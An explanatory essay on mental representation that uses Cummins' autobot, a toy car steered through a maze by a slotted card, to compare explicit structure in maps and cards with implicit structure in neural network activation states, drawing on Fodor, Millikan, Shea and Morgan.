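# Explicit and Implicit Structure in Representations: Cummins' Autobot and the Activation States of Neural Networks

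## Representations, their parts and what they are meant to explain

In philosophy of mind and cognitive science, a representation is a part of a system that stands for something else, usually something outside the system. Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists use representations to explain how a person, an animal or a machine manages a task. A driver who has never been to Ghent can find the station there with a map. The brain is thought to do something similar, using an inner stand-in to produce behaviour that suits the thing represented. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, describes this as a central idea of cognitive science, though some researchers dispute how much of cognition needs it.

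Much of a map's usefulness comes from having lines that are arranged roughly as the streets are, and anyone can point to the line for a given street. An artificial neural network can also guide behaviour through a structured world, but a researcher who looks at its internal activity at one moment may find nothing that corresponds to a street. The philosopher Robert Cummins gave an example similar to the map with his autobot, a car that a slotted card steers through a maze. People have disagreed since the 1980s about how to interpret cases like the network.

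### Vehicle, content and constituent

A street map is a sheet of inked paper that represents the layout of a town. Philosophers call the paper and ink the *vehicle* and the layout the *content*. The two differ in most of their properties. The paper can be folded, for example, and the town is several miles wide. Egan points out in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* that a representation has its effects through its vehicle. Her example is an adding machine in which two physical states together cause a third. One mapping takes these states to numerals, and a second takes the numerals to numbers. Under these mappings, the states that represent 2 and 3 cause the state that represents 5, but the numbers themselves cause nothing.

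A sentence is a vehicle too, and it has parts that represent. In "Louise called Abdel" the word "Louise" stands for Louise, and swapping the two names gives a sentence with the same parts and a different meaning. A part of a representation that itself represents something is a *constituent*. The letter "b" in "Abdel" is a part of the sentence but not a constituent, since it stands for nothing. Linguists also require a constituent to be a step in the one standard way of breaking down the sentence. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on the language of thought says that "Trenton has" is therefore not a constituent of "the candidate from Trenton has a toupee". Pictures have no such standard breakdown. The word "red" can be separated from the rest of the phrase "a red dog", but the redness in a painting of a red dog can't be separated from the dog's shape, because the same patch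 of paint shows both.

Patterns of activity are the third relevant kind of vehicle. While a network processes a photograph, some of its units are highly active and others nearly inactive, and the whole pattern may represent a face even though no single unit represents an eye or a chin. A representation doesn't need constituents. *In Defense of Representation* (Markman and Dietrich, 2000) defines the core notion as an internal state that carries information the system uses in pursuing its goals. The metal strip in a thermostat meets this definition, because its curvature varies with the room's temperature and controls the heater. The paper lists compositional structure, or having constituents, as one of five optional properties, along with others such as lasting a long time or being abstract. Anyone who claims that a given representation has constituents therefore needs evidence for it.

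### A chess program that builds the wrong position

Representations can be wrong, and a theory of representation must allow for this. Simple causal theories, on which a representation's content is whatever causes it, have trouble doing so. Suppose a horse seen at dusk sometimes triggers the internal state that cows normally trigger. If the state's content is whatever causes it, the state means "cow or horse" and is correct in both cases. The philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) still treats it as a problem any theory must address, now that the theories have to cover machine learning as well as brains.

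Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, starts instead from error and asks what makes it possible. His main example is a chess program in an endgame, with a lone enemy king against the program's king, bishop and knight. The program stores a position as a table of rows and columns, with a piece or a zero in each cell. Before the program moves, a look-ahead routine works through a short sequence in which the enemy king steps into the corner, the program's king moves, and the enemy king steps out again. To assess the sequence, the routine needs a table for the final position, which Cummins labels P2, but it builds one for a different position, P3. P3 is a stalemate, in which the player to move is not in check but has no legal move, so the game is a draw. The program therefore rejects its own king move as leading to stalemate, although it does not.

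The table is a perfect representation of P3, and it would be correct in a game that had reached P3. Cummins calls P3 the table's content and P2 its *target*, which is what the table is supposed to represent on that occasion. Error is a mismatch between content and target. A mismatch can occur only if different things determine content and target, because if either determined the other, every representation would be correct.

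On Cummins' account, the function of the mechanism that produces a representation and the state of the world together determine the representation's target. A chess program might have a variable named CURRENT_POSITION. The programmer designed the program's other routines to treat whatever table is stored there as the current position, so the program will play badly if the table shows some other position. In another of Cummins' examples, a bell causes Pavlov's dog to produce a representation of food. This is an error if the mechanism that produced it is for representing the present sound, but not if the mechanism is for representing the stimulus to expect next.

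Cummins distinguishes error from falsehood with the example of a student who has learnt that people recognise letters more easily in words than alone, and that the same holds for words and pronounceable non-words taken together. The student remembers only the first truth and picks it in a multiple-choice examination that asks for the best description of the effect. The answer is true, but choosing it is an error because the second truth is the better description.

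This leaves content, which must have a source independent of the occasion of use. Cummins derives it from the representation's own structure through isomorphism, a one-to-one match between the elements of two structures that preserves the relations among them. Millikan (2021), in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, doubts that this can work without regard to the user. The same table could depict any chess position on a suitable reading, so something has to settle which reading counts. Her objection concerns how a vehicle gets its content. It does not undermine the distinction between content and target, which has a close equivalent in her own theory.

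### The explanatory constraint

Cummins also holds theories of representation to what he calls the explanatory constraint, which says that a theory should underwrite the explanations cognitive science gives by appeal to representations. Scientists use representation to explain how creatures think, plan and believe things, so defining representation in terms of thinking or believing would make their explanations circular. Cummins describes a circle in which rationality explains belief, representation explains rationality, and belief explains representation. To avoid this, the definition can't use words like "means", "refers", "believes" and "intends". His reasons are methodological. He admits that ontology doesn't trouble him much, including whether representation fits a strictly physical inventory of the world.

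The constraint also suggests when appealing to representations explains nothing. Martínez gives the example of someone running to catch a ball. The catcher might compute where the ball will land from an estimate of its initial position and acceleration. Or the catcher might just run so that the ball seems to move at constant velocity, and end up in the right place with no inner model of the flight. If the second account is right, a representation of the ball's path doesn't help explain the catch. The same test applies to structure. If a theorist says a representation has parts and relations, these ought to help explain what the system does.

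Egan would disagree with part of this. She accepts that vehicles are real and have causal effects, but thinks that the computational theory of a system already explains its success without mentioning what the vehicles represent. That theory covers the function the system computes, how it computes it, and how its inner states vary with outer conditions. She treats talk of content as a gloss that helps connect the theory with the ability scientists set out to explain. Cummins needs content to be more than a gloss, since he thinks a representation guides behaviour well because its structure matches the thing represented. But both can ask whether the structure of a *vehicle* makes a difference to behaviour.

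### Networks and symbol systems

An artificial neural network consists of many simple *units* and the connections among them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes the usual layout. Input units take their activity from the data, for instance from the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Hidden units compute theirs from the units that feed them, and output units deliver the result. Every connection has a *weight*, a positive or negative number that fixes how strongly one unit affects another. A unit's activity $a_j$ depends on the activities $a_i$ of the units that send to it and on the weights $w_{ij}$ of the connections:

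$$a_j = f\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i\Big)$$

The function $f$ adjusts the sum in a fixed way and might squeeze it into the range from 0 to 1. If two senders have activities of 1 and 0.5, and the weights are 0.8 and −0.4, the sum is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6.

The *activation state* of a group of units is the list of their activity levels at one moment. For example, three hidden units with activity levels of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.9 are in the state (0.6, 0.1, 0.9). This list is a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. Activation states change with every input, whereas the weights normally stay fixed after training.

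The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The training procedure presents an example, compares the network's output with the desired output, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would bring the two closer. The most widely used method is backpropagation. After many repetitions, the network may do well even on examples it wasn't trained on. The designer chooses the layout and the examples, but nobody decides in advance what a particular hidden unit will respond to.

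For this reason it can be hard to say what the vehicles in a trained network are. Early work on image classifiers suggested that single units encode attributes such as *red* or *vertical edge*. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, report that many researchers now look instead to directions in the space of activation states, each involving many units. They also complain about a confusion of vehicle with content in this work, where "feature" sometimes means the direction inside the network and sometimes what that direction stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

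A classical symbol system, by contrast, writes and rewrites strings of symbols according to rules, as an ordinary computer program does. Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn compared the two in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), using the deliberately trivial task of inferring A from "A and B". Whenever a string of the form "P&Q" appears on the classical machine's tape, the machine writes whatever string stands in the place of P, however long it is. The token "A&B" literally contains a token of "A", and the rule works by picking out that part. The network has one node for "A and B" connected to another for "A", so that activity in the first causes activity in the second. It reaches the same conclusion, but the first node does not contain the second.

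The labels in a diagram of the network can hide this. The label "A&B" contains the letter "A", but the network would go through the same steps if someone relabelled every node. Replacing each node with a pattern over a hundred units would not by itself give the representation constituents either. The pattern has a hundred parts, but on Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition these are constituents only if they have the right contents of their own.

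They used this to challenge connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind through such networks. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and a system that builds both thoughts from the same parts automatically has this "systematicity". A network could have the state for one thought but not the other, so even when it has both, the fact that it is a network does not explain why.

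Fodor and Pylyshyn left networks a modest role, as a description of how brains might implement a symbol system. As *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) explains, a network's internal states would then be no use for understanding mental representation. Some connectionists were content with implementation, while more radical ones expected networks to replace symbols altogether. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, rejected the premise because connectionists had already made numerous attempts to build structured representations into networks. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued that classical theories face the same problem. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts his claim that a machine can compute over reusable symbols for John, Mary and loving and still fail to be systematic.

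Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, concede that someone could contrive an unsystematic symbol system, say by adding a rule that only one of the names may come first. But they reply that such a rule is an extra complication that needs its own justification, whereas a symbol system is systematic without it. Their best illustration is a language with just four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A bare list of the four would produce perfect behaviour without explaining why every mind that speaks the language has all four. They also found failures in a network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had trained on strings of invented words and presented as an answer to the challenge. Those failures are weak evidence about other networks, but the argument about the list would apply even to a network that never made a mistake.

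The list has no structure for an explanation to appeal to. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that such structure must be physical. They took the classical view literally, so that the relation of part to whole among symbols must correspond to some physical relation among brain states, and these physical properties must cause the behaviour. An activation state in which no unit or group of units stands for John does not obviously meet that demand. Yet a network in that state may respond in all the right ways to the difference between John's loving the girl and the girl's loving John. This raises the question of whether a system can use structure that is not physically present in its representations.

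## The autobot: a car steered through a maze by a slotted card

The autobot is an imaginary toy car in Cummins' book on targets and attitudes. It has no driver and doesn't sense the walls of the maze. The structure that gets it through is in a slotted card, which anyone could take out and measure, whereas they would have to infer the structure in a network from behaviour such as responding correctly to "John loves the girl".

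### How the card steers the car

In *Structural Semantics*, Johnson (2002) reprints Cummins' drawing of the car and explains how it works. Cog wheels on the rear axle pull the card through the car, parallel to the ground, as the car moves. A jagged slit runs along the card, and a pin in the slit controls the tie rods, the bars that turn the front wheels.

In the simplest arrangement, a straight stretch of the slit keeps the pin in the middle while the car rolls down a straight corridor. Where the slit jogs to the left, its edge pushes the pin sideways, the pin moves the tie rods, and the front wheels turn left. When the slit returns to the middle, the wheels straighten and the car continues in its new direction.

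The cogs matter as much as the slit. They share an axle with the rear wheels, so the card advances a fixed length with each turn of the wheels and stops when the car stops. This keeps the card in step with the car without a clock, and the length of card that has passed the pin records how far the car has travelled.

Toy makers sold cars much like this about 25 years before Cummins' book. The Computer History Museum's *Programmable toy car* is a Hasbro "Amaze-a-Matics" Chevrolet from 1969, which came with six ready-made cards and ten that the owner could program. Mettoy sold a British version. According to the Brighton Toy Museum's *Computacar* page, the motor drew a stiff card through guides under the car, and the card's two edges pushed against levers. One edge steered the car left, right or straight ahead, and the other made it go forwards, go backwards or pause. The Autopian's *Before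 Microchips and Big Trak There Were Toy Cars You Programmed* calls the Hasbro cars "essentially cam-cars". The autobot's card is also a cam, a shaped machine part that pushes another part back and forth as it moves, like the lobes that open the valves in a car engine.

### A picture of the route or a plot of the steering

Johnson calls the slit isomorphic to the path through the maze. Each groove to the left or right represents a turn in that direction. Her description doesn't settle which of two quite different cards the autobot uses.

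The slit might be a picture of the route seen from above. If the route shifts to the left and then continues in its original direction, so does the slit. Or the slit might be a plot of steering against distance. Position along the card then corresponds to how far the car has gone, and the slit's sideways position to how far the front wheels should turn at that point. In such a plot, the slit returns to the middle after a left turn, although the car now faces another way.

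Only the picture looks like the maze, but it wouldn't work in the car Johnson describes if the pin's sideways position sets the angle of the wheels. If the route shifts to the left halfway along, the second half of the slit lies to the left of the first, so the pin would stay on the left for the rest of the journey and the car would go round in circles. At a right-angled corner, the slit runs straight across the card, and the pin would jam against the edge because the cogs pull the card only lengthways. The car couldn't follow a route that doubles back either, since the slit would have to turn back towards the end of the card that has already gone past.

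A plot has none of these problems. If the car's axles are a distance $W$ apart and its front wheels are at an angle $\delta(s)$ after it has travelled a distance $s$, its heading $\theta$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta}{ds} = \frac{\tan\delta(s)}{W}$$

The card supplies $\delta$ for every $s$. To work out the path from the card, a mathematician would add up the changes of heading, and then add up the small steps that the car takes in each heading:

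$$x(s) = \int_0^s \cos\theta(u)\,du, \qquad y(s) = \int_0^s \sin\theta(u)\,du$$

Given a starting point and a starting direction, the plot therefore determines the whole path. The car doesn't need to do this arithmetic, because rolling with its wheels at the right angle takes it along the path. If the slit were a picture of the path, the car would need a different mechanism, perhaps with a compass to compare the slit's direction with the car's.

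So the card that would work in this car is the plot, which doesn't look much like a maze. That weakens the example for anyone who wants a representation to look like its object. It matters less for the comparison with networks, because both kinds of card have a separate stretch for each corridor and each turn, in the right order.

### A worked route

The following route is an invented example, not one of Cummins' own. The car drives 2 m straight ahead, turns left, drives 1 m, turns right, and drives 3 m to the exit. The cogs draw 5 cm of card through the car for every metre it travels. A plotted card for this route needs a 10 cm straight stretch, a notch to the left, a 5 cm straight stretch, a notch to the right, and a 15 cm straight stretch.

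The notches also take up some card. If each turn is a quarter-circle with a radius of 20 cm, the car covers about 31 cm in it, so each notch is about 1.6 cm long. If the axles are 10 cm apart, the formula for the heading gives $\tan\delta = 10/20$, so the notch has to hold the front wheels at about 27 degrees. This ignores the time the wheels take to swing over. The whole card is about 33 cm long. A picture of the same route at the same scale would be about 27 cm long and 7 cm wide, with a stretch of slit running straight across it.

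### Three ways to fail

Suppose someone puts in a card made for another maze, and its slit runs straight for 5 cm before the first notch to the left. The car turns left after 1 m and hits a wall, although every part of it has worked properly. In Cummins' terms, the card's content doesn't match its target, because the card is right for a maze with a turn after 1 m and the car is using it for this one. The card holder is similar to the chess program's variable CURRENT_POSITION, because the car uses whatever card is in the holder as the card for the present maze. Cummins calls the use of a representation for a particular target an *application*. He says that only applications can be correct or mistaken, so a card that isn't in use is neither.

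A card made for a different maze will sometimes work. If it comes from a maze whose first corridor is 2.05 m long but is otherwise the same, the car turns 5 cm late and may well get through. Johnson quotes a passage in which Cummins considers a similar case, where a system gets around one place using a map that perfectly fits a slightly different place. Cummins argues that to explain how well the system does, we have to know how accurately the map represents the place where the system actually is. The map's perfect fit with the other place helps only if we also know how alike the two places are.

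A card can also be the right one and go in the wrong way round. The slit passes right through the card, so the pin can follow it whichever face is up and whichever end goes in first. For the invented route, this gives four possible journeys:

| How the card goes in | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Right side up, correct end first | 2 m, left, 1 m, right, 3 m |
| Turned over, correct end first | 2 m, right, 1 m, left, 3 m |
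| Right side up, far end first | 3 m, left, 1 m, right, 2 m |
| Turned over, far end first | 3 m, right, 1 m, left, 2 m |

Johnson discusses a card inserted upside down, so that grooves meant for left turns produce right turns and the car drives a mirror image of the route. If the card is instead inserted far end first, without being turned over, the car takes the wrong route from the entrance but the right one from the exit back to the entrance. This holds for any route, because rotating the card by half a turn reverses the order of the turns and swaps left and right, just as the return trip does.

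Cummins doesn't blame the card for these failures. He says of a badly oriented map that "the correct information is there; you just do not or cannot exploit it." Johnson notes that, on Cummins' strict separation of target from content, the upside-down card leads to an error of performance (behaviour that doesn't serve the system's goals), not an error of representation. Millikan finds this peculiar because it implies that the application of a representation can be correct even though the system breaks down as a result of trying to use it. She and Cummins could agree that the car crashed because this slit went past the pin in this orientation. As with the chess table, they disagree about whether the user helps to determine the content.

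Even with the right card inserted the right way round, the car goes off course if its wheels slip. Suppose the floor is dusty and the car moves only 90 cm for each metre its rear wheels roll. The left notch still reaches the pin after 10 cm of card, but the car has gone only 1.8 m, so it starts the first turn 0.2 m early. It then turns 81 degrees instead of 90. The right turn is too small by the same amount, so if no wall has stopped the car, it ends up facing the right way but in the wrong place. Its three straight stretches are 0.6 m too short in total.

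The autobot cannot correct for wheel slip. A driver with a map would see that the corner was still some way off, but the card moves with the wheels, and nothing in the car responds to the corner. The card steers well only while wheel rotation is a good guide to distance, so both the card's shape and the tyres' grip help explain the car's success.

### Which features of the card do the work

Changing one feature of the card and leaving the rest alone shows whether that feature matters. If the left notch is 1 cm further along the card, the car turns 20 cm later. If the notch is longer, the car turns through a larger angle. An extra notch produces an extra turn. In each case, someone who knew how the car was built could predict the new route.

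Painting the card red doesn't affect the car's steering, and writing "turn left" or even "turn right" beside the left notch wouldn't either. The words would mean something to a person who read them, but the pin touches only the edges of the slit.

A very thick card wouldn't fit into the car, and a very thin one might buckle instead of pushing the pin. Within those limits, thickness has no effect on the route. The card has to be stiff enough for the car to steer at all, but the position and direction of the notches, not the stiffness, explain why the car turns left after 2 m rather than right after 3 m.

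Which features of a card affect the steering also depends on the car. In the Computacar, the levers press on the card's outer edges, so a slit down the middle would have no effect. A car with a light sensor could steer by colour, and then the red paint might send it into a wall.

Each stretch of the slit also steers the car separately, because the pin is at only one point at a time, although the whole slit is there from the start. If someone cut off most of the last 15 cm, the car would still make both turns. If someone cut the card into pieces and taped them together in another order, the car would drive a new route made of the same straights and turns. Swapping the left and right notches makes the car turn right and then left, much as swapping the names in "Louise called Abdel" changes who called whom. The notches are constituents of the card because each stands for a turn, and they also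 push the pin.

### Who compared the card with a network

Cummins introduced the autobot for a different purpose. As Johnson explains, it illustrates a problem for Cummins' theory of content, because the slit matches the path in more than one way, as the upside-down card shows. This problem does not depend on neural networks. Cummins replies that the multiple matches do not harm explanation, because what matters is whether the target is among the things the card represents.

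Cummins does mention networks in the book's opening chapter. He says many people suppose that networks limit the kinds of representation that are possible and change what representations can explain. They suppose this, he says, because computation in a network is local but its representations are distributed over many units, so no single step operates on a whole representation. He allows that one theory of representation might not cover both networks and symbol systems.

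In her review, Millikan draws a contrast closer to the one between card and network. She observes that Cummins seems interested in structure *within* a representation, as in a good map of Chicago, and contrasts this with the dance honeybees use to direct one another to nectar. Rotating the dance by 20 degrees corresponds to a 20-degree change in the direction of the nectar. A single dance may have little structure of its own, because most of the structure that matches the world is in the relations among all the dances a bee could perform.

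In a later, direct comparison between the autobot and a neural network, the card corresponds to the network's connection weights. The weights are all present at once, as the slit is, and they act on whatever input arrives. The card is harder to compare with a single activation state, because an activation state may last only a moment and needn't have a part for each corridor.

William Ramsey describes a similar car in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), with a groove that guides it round a curve. He uses it to argue that a structure inside a machine can serve as a map even if nobody is in there to read it. The argument fits his complaint, in the chapter *Representation in classical computational theories*, that researchers, especially philosophers, have based their view of computational representations on beliefs and other everyday notions. Nobody would say a car has beliefs because it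 has a groove. Cummins assumes that the autobot's card represents something and asks what follows if it represents several things at once, whereas Ramsey's car is meant for readers who doubt that such a mindless device represents anything.

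## When a card counts as a map: isomorphism and use

Anyone who shares that doubt can call the autobot's card a cam instead of a representation. Few mechanics would say that an engine's camshaft represents anything. Cummins counts the card as a representation because its slit has the same structure as the route. Critics reply that, on the usual definition of "same structure", the card shares its structure with many other things, and that only the car's use of the card can single out the route.

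### Matching the slit to the route

Mathematicians call two structures *isomorphic* if they have the same form. A structure here is a set of elements together with some relations among them. Suppose one structure has a set of elements $A$ and a relation $R$, and another has a set $B$ and a relation $S$. A function $f$ that pairs each element of $A$ with a different element of $B$, leaving none over, is an isomorphism if, for all $x$ and $y$ in $A$,

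$$R(x,y) \iff S\big(f(x),f(y)\big)$$

The relation $R$ holds between two elements of the first structure exactly when $S$ holds between the corresponding elements of the second. If there are more relations, each one must be paired with a relation in the other structure, and the same condition must hold for every pair.

The card for the invented route has five stretches of slit, which go with five stretches of the route:

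| Stretch of slit | Stretch of route |
|---|---|
| 10 cm straight | 2 m corridor |
| notch to the left | left turn |
| 5 cm straight | 1 m corridor |
| notch to the right | right turn |
| 15 cm straight | 3 m corridor |

Let $R$ be "reaches the pin directly before" and $S$ be "comes directly before on the way to the exit". The 10 cm straight reaches the pin directly before the left notch, and the 2 m corridor comes directly before the left turn. The 10 cm straight does not reach the pin directly before the 5 cm straight, and the 2 m corridor does not come directly before the 1 m corridor. The other pairs agree in the same way, so the pairing is an isomorphism. Of the 120 ways to pair five things with five others, only this one preserves the order.

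The same pairing preserves relative length. The last straight is the longest on the card, and the last corridor is the longest in the maze. The first straight is twice as long as the second, and the corresponding corridors have the same ratio.

Cards and mazes will rarely match this neatly. If the last corridor had a doorway that nothing on the card corresponded to, the route would have one more element than the card. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, therefore thinks that theories of this kind probably need a *homomorphism*, which also preserves relations but can pair several elements with one and leave some elements of the thing represented unpaired. Johnson also builds her theory on homomorphism. The arguments about use apply to both isomorphism and homomorphism.

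### Cummins' picture theory

Cummins uses isomorphism to define content and calls the result the picture theory of representation. If a representation is isomorphic to something, each object in the representation represents the object paired with it, each relation represents the relation paired with it, and each state of affairs (some objects standing in a relation) represents the matching state of affairs. On the card, the left notch represents the left turn, and the relation "reaches the pin directly before" represents the relation "comes directly before on the route". The left notch reaching the pin directly before the 5 cm straight therefore represents the left turn coming directly before the 1 m corridor.

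On this theory, an element represents something only as part of a structure. In its place on the card, the left notch represents the turn after 2 m, but if someone cut it out, the scrap would suit any left turn of the same size. The word "Louise", by contrast, can stand for Louise even when it is alone on a name badge. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, describes a map with unlabelled dots, each of which arguably refers to a particular location through its distances from the other marks.

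Cummins doesn't think English sentences represent in this sense. They convey messages by convention, without being isomorphic to what they are about. Millikan thinks he overlooks the relations between sentences. Replacing "John" with "June" in "John loves Jane" changes one part of the sentence and one part of the situation it describes. A set of sentences can therefore match a set of situations, even if a single sentence looks nothing like its situation.

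On the picture theory, as Millikan describes it, a representation represents everything to which it is isomorphic, and represents all of these things equally. Since isomorphism is symmetric, the card and the maze represent each other equally. The card also represents itself. Morgan recounts that the philosopher Nelson Goodman used facts like these to attack theories that explain representation by resemblance, because everything resembles itself but we don't normally think everything represents itself.

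Cummins can accept these results because he takes his use of "represents" from mathematics, where they are harmless. He treats being *about* something as a separate matter that depends on application. The card is about this maze when the car uses it to navigate this maze. The maze isn't about the card, since nothing uses the maze to deal with the card.

### What has to be settled before two things match

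Millikan objects that a mathematician's structures come with their elements and relations already specified, whereas a piece of card does not. To match the card to the route, we divide the slit into five stretches, but we could also divide the card into 33 one-centimetre strips or into its paper fibres. The parts stand in countless relations, such as one being smoother than another or nearer to a certain corner. Even after we choose the elements and relations, there may be several ways to pair them with things in the world, and a *projection rule* settles which pairing we use.

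A short proof shows how cheap isomorphism is without these choices. Take any five things, say five guests at a dinner, and let a function $g$ pair the stretches of slit with the guests at random. Then define a relation $S^*$ among the guests:

$$S^*(u,v) \iff R\big(g^{-1}(u),\,g^{-1}(v)\big)$$

Here $g^{-1}(u)$ is the stretch paired with guest $u$. One guest stands in $S^*$ to another exactly when the first guest's stretch reaches the pin immediately before the second guest's does. This makes $g$ an isomorphism by definition. If any relation will do, the card represents the dinner party and everything else with five parts. The card can also be divided into a different number of stretches, so it isn't limited to things with five parts. Morgan makes the same point with a map of the New York subway, whose pattern of connections might also fit a group of neurons in someone's brain.

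The objection also holds without such odd relations. Suppose a second model of the car has a crossed steering linkage, so that its front wheels turn right when the pin moves left. The same card, without being turned over, takes this car along the mirror image of the original route. The card is isomorphic to both routes. Both mappings preserve order and lengths, but a jog to the left corresponds to a left turn in one and a right turn in the other, and nothing on the card singles out either mapping.

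Suppose the maker sells a separate box of cards for each model, and a child with an ordinary car takes the card for the correct maze from another model's box. The card has a notch to the right where the ordinary card has one to the left, so the car hits the wall at the first corner. On the picture theory, this card represents the maze because it is isomorphic to the maze under the crossed rule. Cummins would have to treat it like the upside-down card, as correct but unexploited. Millikan would call it the wrong card. On her account, the function of whatever produces a representation is to produce one its user can read, so how the user reads it is part of the projection rule.

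The example is awkward for Cummins because he wants the match to explain the car's success. Both cards match the maze, but only one gets the ordinary car through it. To explain the difference, he has to mention the linkage as well.

According to Millikan, Cummins accepts that a card can have several contents, as long as content doesn't become indiscriminate. Whether it does depends on which relations count. If only order, length and direction count, the card fits just two routes at a given scale, and a card for another maze will usually fit neither. But the card also fits the dinner party if every relation counts. So Cummins needs to restrict which relations count, and if the user determines the restriction, content is no longer independent of use. Millikan notes that he sometimes writes of a "representational scheme", which would supply the restriction. She thinks his claims make sense only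 relative to a scheme that the system is designed to use.

### Distances that nobody reads yet

A better argument for keeping content independent of use concerns learning. Suppose a walker has a map drawn to scale but looks only at the order of the junctions. Later someone explains the scale, and the walker starts to read distances off the map. The map hasn't changed, so it seems natural to say that the distances were on it all along and that the walker has learnt to use them.

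In *Representation and unexploited content*, Cummins, Blackmon and colleagues (2006) introduce the term *unexploited content* for such cases, in which a representation has content that the system it belongs to can't currently exploit. They argue that any theory of content fit for cognitive science must allow for unexploited content, and that *teleosemantics* can't. Teleosemantics is a family of theories, including Millikan's, on which content depends on the functions of a system's parts, which usually come from evolution or learning. If the map's content is only what the walker is equipped to read, that content didn't include distances until the walker learnt the scale, so it can't explain why the scale was worth learning.

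The autobot's card has a similar unread feature. It is about 33 cm long, so the route is about 6.6 m long, but the car doesn't use this total. The maker could add a gauge that measures existing cards and warns the owner if the battery won't last for the whole route.

This supports Cummins up to a point, but the same reasoning seems absurd in other cases. Shea remarks that the pebbles scattered on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded, under certain mappings, to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India before the British surveyed the country. Few people would say that the pebbles had unexploited content about India, or that they made the survey unnecessary. The walker needed only one extra number, the scale. Someone navigating India with the pebbles would need a list of what each pebble stood for and how the relations between pebbles mapped onto India, and with that list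 they would no longer need the pebbles. So unexploited content is plausible when a short rule would make it usable, but much less plausible when the rule itself would have to contain all the information.

Millikan can also explain the walker's case. The distances on the paper were proportional to the distances on the ground before anyone read them, which is enough to explain why learning the scale was useful. She doesn't need to add that the distances on the paper already counted as content. The dispute here is partly about the word "representation", which she herself suggests replacing with "isomorph" when reading Cummins. His account identifies a fact about the vehicle that exists before the use and explains why the use succeeds. Millikan's account gives a single answer about which route a card represents in a given car, so she can call the card from the wrong box an error.

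### Structure that the system exploits

Shea takes a position between these two. He accepts that structure can determine content, but only if the system uses the structure. His example of structure without use is the alarm calls of vervet monkeys, which have one call each for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards are higher than snakes, so we can define a relation among the calls that matches "higher than". But a monkey that hears the eagle call responds to it without comparing it with the other two, so the relation makes no difference to what the monkey does.

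For a correspondence to be *exploitable* in his sense, the system's processing must be systematically sensitive to the relation among the vehicles. The corresponding things in the world, and the relation among them, must also matter to the system, given the tasks it performs. If the correspondence also directly explains how the system performs those tasks, it determines content.

Place cells in the rat's hippocampus meet these conditions. Each cell is active when the rat is in a particular place. As the rat explores, learning links the cells for neighbouring places, so that activity in one tends to set off activity in the next. The rat can use these links to find the shortest way back to food. The relation "sets off activity in" corresponds to the relation "is near to", and Shea argues that this correspondence helps explain how the rat gets to the food. The colour of the cells also corresponds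 to the world in countless ways, but nothing in the rat's brain responds to the cells' colour.

The autobot exploits the order of the stretches, since taping them together in another order rearranges the journey to match. This makes it less like the monkeys than it might seem from the fact that the pin never compares two notches. The autobot also responds to the length of each straight, but it doesn't exploit the fact that the last is three times as long as the second.

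The crossed linkage is compatible with this account. The match that explains a successful journey pairs a jog to the left with a left turn in the ordinary car and with a right turn in the crossed car. The card therefore has one content in each car, as Millikan wants, and the shape of the slit still helps explain the successful journey, as Cummins wants.

The walker's unread distances don't yet count as exploitable, because the definition requires the system to be sensitive to them already. Shea uses a looser term, "potentially exploitable", for cases where a system could readily adjust, and he says this comes in degrees. The distances on the map would rank high and the pebbles very low. He also describes learning that adds structure to the vehicles themselves. The words "one", "two" and "three" are at first just sounds to a child. Once the child has memorised the sequence, each word tends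 to bring the next to mind, which gives the child a relation among the words to use for counting.

### A map or only a cam

The rat can reach the food from many starting points and by many routes, but with a given card, the autobot reaches the exit from only one starting point and by one route. The card is therefore more like a list of directions than a street map. It can still be a representation, since directions represent too. Shea words his condition to cover both descriptive content, such as "there is a left turn after 2 m", and directive content, such as "turn left after 2 m", and the card could have either.

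If exploiting a correspondence is enough to make the card a map, an engine's camshaft seems to be a map too. Its lobes have to open the valves at the right points in the pistons' movement, so the arrangement of the lobes corresponds to something outside the camshaft, and the engine runs because of that correspondence.

Morgan argues, against William Ramsey, that this liberality is unavoidable. Ramsey holds that the groove in his toy car works as a genuine representation of the road, whereas a *receptor*, such as the infrared sensor in an automatic tap, is only a trigger. Morgan replies that receptors have matching structure too. Fruit flies have neurons whose activity varies with temperature, so relations among levels of activity correspond to relations among temperatures, and the flies use these neurons to avoid heat. An oil warning light has only two states, but it still measures something,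 and a fuel gauge just makes finer distinctions. Morgan concludes that receptors and structural representations are the same thing.

A defender could also require that a system be able to use the representation offline, when the thing represented is absent. Ramsey's car would fail this test because its groove works only while the car is moving. *Lavatera cretica*, a plant related to the hollyhock, would pass. It turns its leaves overnight to face where the sun will rise, and it can keep this up for several days without sunlight, using an internal clock that matches the cycle of day and night. Morgan assumes that the plant has no memories, plans or mental images. So structural representation, even with offline use, doesn't distinguish the mental from the nonmental. This doesn't refute Ramsey, who has agreed that plant clocks might count as structural representations.

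The card's status under Morgan's account is less clear. The account adopts three conditions from the psychologist C. Randy Gallistel. A representation must be homomorphic to the thing it represents, causal relations must establish and sustain the match, and the representation must guide behaviour towards the thing. A Somalian cavefish whose ancestors lived without sunlight for millions of years has an internal clock with a period of 47 hours. Morgan denies that the clock represents anything, because it doesn't respond to anything outside the fish that it helps the fish deal with. The autobot's card meets the first and third conditions. If its maker surveyed the maze before cutting the slit, that would establish the match causally, but nothing would sustain it, because the slit stays the same if someone moves a wall. A card that fitted the maze by luck would have no causal link to it but would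 steer the car just as well.

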